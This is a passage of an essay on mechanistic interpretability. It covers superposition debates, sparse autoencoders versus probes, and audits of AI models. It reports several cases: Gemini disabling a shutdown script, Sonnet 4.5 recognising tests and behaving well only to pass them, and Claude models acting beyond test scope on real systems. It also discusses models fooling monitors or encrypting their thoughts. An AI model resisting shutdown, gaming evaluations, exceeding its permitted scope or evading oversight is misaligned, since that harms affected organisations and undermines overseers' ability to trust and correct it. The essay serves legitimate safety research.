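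A better check is to trace a computation that researchers have already worked out by other means. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in this model raise the probability of years later than the starting year and lower that of earlier ones. The graph correctly traced the answer back to the "11", and many of the features it picked out favoured larger numbers. But some favoured the same numbers whatever the starting year, so one could promote "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another worked only for starting years between 6 and 14. The transcoder had found relevant parts, but they divided the computation differently from the neurons, and it is hard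 to say which division better reflects how the model computes the answer.

### Olah's answer to doubts about scale

Olah acknowledged early on that scale was the main weakness of his approach. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was still optimistic, partly because recurring patterns, such as families of curve detectors, can reduce the work by a factor of ten or more. He also thought society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough. Small circuits could also give researchers a reliable basis for studying larger structures, which he compared to tissues in the body and which might be directly relevant to safety.

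Later papers partly support him. Within four years, researchers went from studying 50,000 parameters to tracing answers in a commercial model, though only for one prompt at a time and with gaps. The amount they have to interpret has also grown. In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson reported that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety.

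### Cammarata's challenge

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's closest collaborators on the vision work, argued that much of this detour had been unnecessary. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, had helped to write "Zoom In" and, like most of the field, had accepted superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that people can read the neurons directly and that he and Olah misread the evidence.

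Part of that evidence was a circuit the two of them found in 2019. InceptionV1 had a clear car detector, but in the next layer the car seemed to spread into a set of neurons that mainly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car across those neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He also now thinks that the neuron that responds to cats and the fronts of cars detects a V shape that both share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

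The stronger part of Cammarata's case is an experiment in which he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret after retraining. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions stood for broader categories, such as cars in general, which divided into particular kinds of car in the larger versions. Under superposition, networks that run short of neurons use the same neuron for unrelated things, so the small versions should have been the hardest to interpret. The results count heavily against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, although Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret.

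For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. Its neurons can have negative activations, so he counts each neuron as two "poles", one for each sign. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

He explains most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs by a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that starts by detecting one thing comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call these inputs unrelated, but each follows from the one before.

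The idea is testable. If it is right, a neuron's meanings should appear one after another in training, each close to an earlier one. We wouldn't expect that order if meanings were packed into neurons arbitrarily. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has looked. The 90% figure is less certain. Almost any neuron has one job if "related" is defined loosely enough, and Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what one regards as a single thing and on how many weak activations one counts.

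### Replies and tests

Olah does not appear to have replied publicly, but *Media Monitor* reports responses from others. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

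Calling this a hunch became less fair in November, when Cammarata's colleagues published measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some really were polysemantic. Short descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text that nearly fits the description.

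Further support came from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

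In the most direct criticism, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's model, the share rose to about 18% when inneratom-ai also counted a group of always-on neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left alone. The study did not test whether each neuron has one job, and inneratom-ai has promised a separate study of the 90% claim.

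All of these tests use models whose weights anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are secret.

### What the challenge does to Olah's programme

Cammarata's argument most weakens the reasoning that led from polysemantic neurons to sparse autoencoders. If neurons are mostly readable, training an autoencoder on them adds reconstruction error and expense to solve a problem that was smaller than it looked. Arora and colleagues had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features are.

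It counts less against the toy model, which showed only that superposition can happen, and against autoencoders trained elsewhere in a transformer. All the neurons in a transformer add their outputs to the same list of numbers at each token. There are many more neurons than entries in that list, so their directions would have to overlap there even if every neuron had only one meaning. Researchers may still need autoencoders to read this shared list, which is where the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from.

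If features are mostly neurons, the programme's older claims are better supported. "Zoom In" argued that people can understand features and read circuits from the weights between them, and both would be easier. Clear neurons in large, capable models would also fit Olah's guess that interpretability improves as models approach human ability. And because neurons are parts of the model itself, a list of them would be complete. That would remove one of the biggest gaps in the plan to check a model by listing all its features.

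However, someone who had the list for the largest Gemma model would know every neuron's main function but would still have to work out what some 286,000 of them were doing together on each token. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions also work best where neurons fire strongly, and error that rises only slightly on average could still rise a lot on a few rare inputs, which are the ones an auditor most wants to know about.

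## Would that understanding make AI safer, and soon enough?

A complete, readable list of a model's parts makes AI safer only if people can use it to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Researchers disagree about how much they need to understand to do that. Some are working towards a nearly complete account of how models compute. Others use whatever evidence from inside the model helps them solve a particular problem. Some critics think looking for mechanisms is a mistake.

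### The case for full understanding

Olah's belief that people can understand a network almost completely still has defenders. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gave two reasons for the long effort, one of which draws on programming. Programmers who debug by printing out a value here and there learn a little at a time and may form a misleading picture. When they switch to a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, they discover many wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would similarly help people tell apart two explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is cooperating or only pretending to.

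Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. Without knowing why a safety method works, people can't tell when it will stop working. If they do know, they can work out which changes would break it, or at least notice before it fails. Olah made much the same point with his bridge example.

Full understanding is hard to define, but Gao argues that researchers can still measure progress towards it. They can test an explanation of a feature by replacing the feature's real activations with the ones the explanation predicts and checking whether the model gets worse. They can test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers start with weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones.

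Researchers have made some progress. In 2022, one team explained a simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. That explanation left out the MLP layers. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easier to interpret, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models contain circuits this simple. Gao hopes the field can next produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

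A commenter on Gao's post thought the goal was unattainable because models contain far more detail than a person can take in. Even answering one question with certainty means showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the answer. The commenter also asked why the work should be called ambitious if researchers settle for good informal arguments. The commenter is right about literal completeness, but the aim is still different, since Gao would keep trying to shrink the unexplained part after a particular problem had been solved.

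In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he wanted something like a brain scan that would have a high chance of revealing whether a model tends to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat any problems they found, and scan it again.

Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, so the 2027 goal looks more like a target than a forecast. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, the scan could easily come years after the systems that most need it. Researchers also had many features left to find. Amodei believed even a small model might have a billion or more, many times the number Anthropic had found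 in Claude 3 Sonnet. He hoped controls on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability.

### The case for solving particular problems

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once shared the ambitious aim. By September 2025 he thought its most ambitious version was "probably dead", according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained why the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

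The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. The error fell but stayed well above zero, and the team couldn't say what a smaller error allowed anyone to do. It now starts from a problem that matters for making AGI safe and looks for a version it can test on current models, which it calls a proxy task. For instance, researchers might try to predict which change to a prompt will stop a model from misbehaving, then make the change to check the prediction. The team first tries the methods that take the least effort and develops new ones only when those fail.

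Its study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much researchers can learn with simple methods, without looking inside the model. The model was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time.

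Nanda and colleagues think there is a large enough chance of AGI within two to five years that work producing useful results in that time is especially valuable. They would favour the same approach if AGI were 20 years away, because they expect research with regular feedback to progress faster. They do not want ambitious work to stop, and call it "one bet among several".

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Famous examples can't settle this, because people remember the curiosity-driven research that succeeded and forget the rest. Nanda and colleagues also admit that their method can go wrong. A lie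 detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a proxy task and miss every model that lies competently.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think the approach rests on a false assumption. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which have huge numbers of parts that interact weakly. Meteorologists predict rain by studying pressure and temperature rather than following each molecule of air, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

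They also argue that an explanation short enough to hold in mind must leave things out, including the rare cases where danger often lies. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

Olah never promised a short explanation. He compares it to an operating system's source code, which nobody memorises but engineers can consult one part at a time. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs leave some of the computation unexplained, and nobody knows whether that includes the dangerous part.

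Hendrycks and Hiscott then turn to the field's record. In BERT, an early language model, researchers found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared in another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found that it explained less when they changed the questions' format slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier. These barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Saliency maps don't identify a network's parts, so their failure is weak evidence against Olah's programme, but the language-model cases count against it.

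Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that Amodei's comparison with a brain scan suits this approach better than it suits mechanistic interpretability, because an MRI scan shows which brain regions are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

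### Trying it on real problems

DeepMind's decision to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders followed a direct test. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect users asking a model for help with something harmful, including users who disguise the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which is about the simplest detector available:

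score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the model's activations at one layer, and researchers choose the weights by training on labelled examples. A high score means the request is probably harmful. The autoencoder version applied the same formula to a few features instead of all the activations. The team expected this to generalise better, since a detector with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

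They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available model, and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training data, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did significantly worse than the original probe, so the reconstruction had evidently lost some of the information about harmful intent.

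The features also helped the team notice that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, which the team then corrected. This correction may have helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods gave similar results when used to look for faults of this kind.

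Detecting harmful requests required only a useful signal. The probe produces a score but doesn't show how the model recognises harm, and that score may be enough for sorting requests.

Amodei describes an auditing game at Anthropic in which one team secretly gave a language model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. Olah's group had once played the same game with image classifiers. The teams needed a correct idea of what the model was trying to do, which a single score would not have given them, but they did not need a full account of the network. The teams that succeeded with interpretability tools might also have succeeded without them.

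The most practical case comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove that recognition with a steering vector, a direction they could subtract from the model's activations:

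- v = activations on a prompt that suggests a test − activations on a prompt that doesn't
- new activations = a − c × v

Here, *a* is the original list of activations and *c* sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. That figure may be too low, because the method only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be too high, because interfering with activations can have side effects that look like misbehaviour. Either way, the 0% was no longer reliable.

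The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoder features did not beat it. Lindsey's team succeeded with very little understanding of how Sonnet 4.5 worked, which supports Nanda's position. The result also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's position, since a direction found by contrasting two prompts is much closer to representation engineering than to a circuit. But it makes their claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" look too strong, at least if "interpretability" includes all work on a model's internals.

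### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's own interpretability team had moved in the same direction. For most of its history, the team's main aim was full understanding. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at levels of abstraction other than features and circuits.

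One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. DeepMind could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model's confusion was visible in its written reasoning. If a model works out what to do without writing anything, researchers will have to examine its activations instead.

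The other pressure comes from actual incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately turned on internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that these actions affected real people and organisations.

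Anthropic checked for further incidents by searching about 481 million transcripts and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This did not require interpretability. But as Lindsey points out, explaining an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. For example, a model that believes its target is simulated has made a different mistake from one that knows the target is real and carries on.

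Some of the team's newer tools are meant for questions like this. The Jacobian lens identifies the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each activation would affect values later in the network, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in text. In Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported that some positions give very noisy tables. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group and mostly discards the poor ones. It reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but it doesn't show which circuits produced them.

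Lindsey's reasons are mainly about urgency, and they leave open whether full understanding is possible. Olah was already describing partial understanding as a fallback in 2021, so he could support the new work without giving up the older goal, and the update isn't evidence that he has changed his mind. Lindsey also disagrees with Nanda's team about method. According to the team, he prefers to explore a strange behaviour freely and finds objective tests useful mainly at the end.

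### What the case for low risk rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that interpretability is far from enough to support a safety argument by itself. The report's case that misaligned models pose little risk rests on eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the claim about severe misalignment with experience from earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment.

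Interpretability can contribute to the alignment assessment, but none of the eight claims is that anyone understands how the models compute. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This problem spoiled the first results for Sonnet 4.5.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, reviewed this part of the case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief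 and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

Models' limited capability becomes a weaker reason for reassurance with every new model. Olah's auditing argument was meant to offer a lasting one, but by METR's assessment Anthropic does not yet have it.

### How much understanding, and how soon?

The strongest argument against settling for partial understanding is that a model trained with an interpretability tool may learn to fool the people using it, as Olah and his co-authors warned early on. A commenter on Gao's post argued that this limits how well any pragmatic method can work. Researchers who know what causes a model to deceive could correct the problem at its source, and might be harder to fool. Another commenter added that, in the worst case, a model might encrypt its thoughts.

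The danger depends on what a probe is meant to detect. DeepMind's probe is meant to detect harmful intent in what the user wrote, which the model has no obvious reason to conceal. The model may have a reason to conceal its own deception. Nobody knows whether full understanding would be harder to evade, because nobody has achieved it for a model capable of trying to evade it.

People who agree on all this can still disagree about how soon research needs to produce results. The first commenter thought ambitious research was worth doing if it "could lead somewhere given 10 years of effort", perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Nanda's team cares most about the next two to five years, so it may turn down a project that the commenter would fund, even if they agree on how likely it is to succeed.

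Interpretability could progress faster if AI systems do the research. Nanda and colleagues report that agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations, and Cammarata, who thinks neurons are mostly readable as they are, wants to run experiments on them "at agentic scale". AI may soon do much more research of all kinds. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research by mid-July. But automation also speeds up work on capabilities, so it gives interpretability more time only if it speeds up interpretability more.

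It would also mean relying on AI systems to explain other AI systems, which Olah worried about in 2023. Gao's tests partly address this worry, because people can use them to check an explanation without trusting the system that wrote it. But an explanation that passes the tests on ordinary text could still be wrong about rare inputs.
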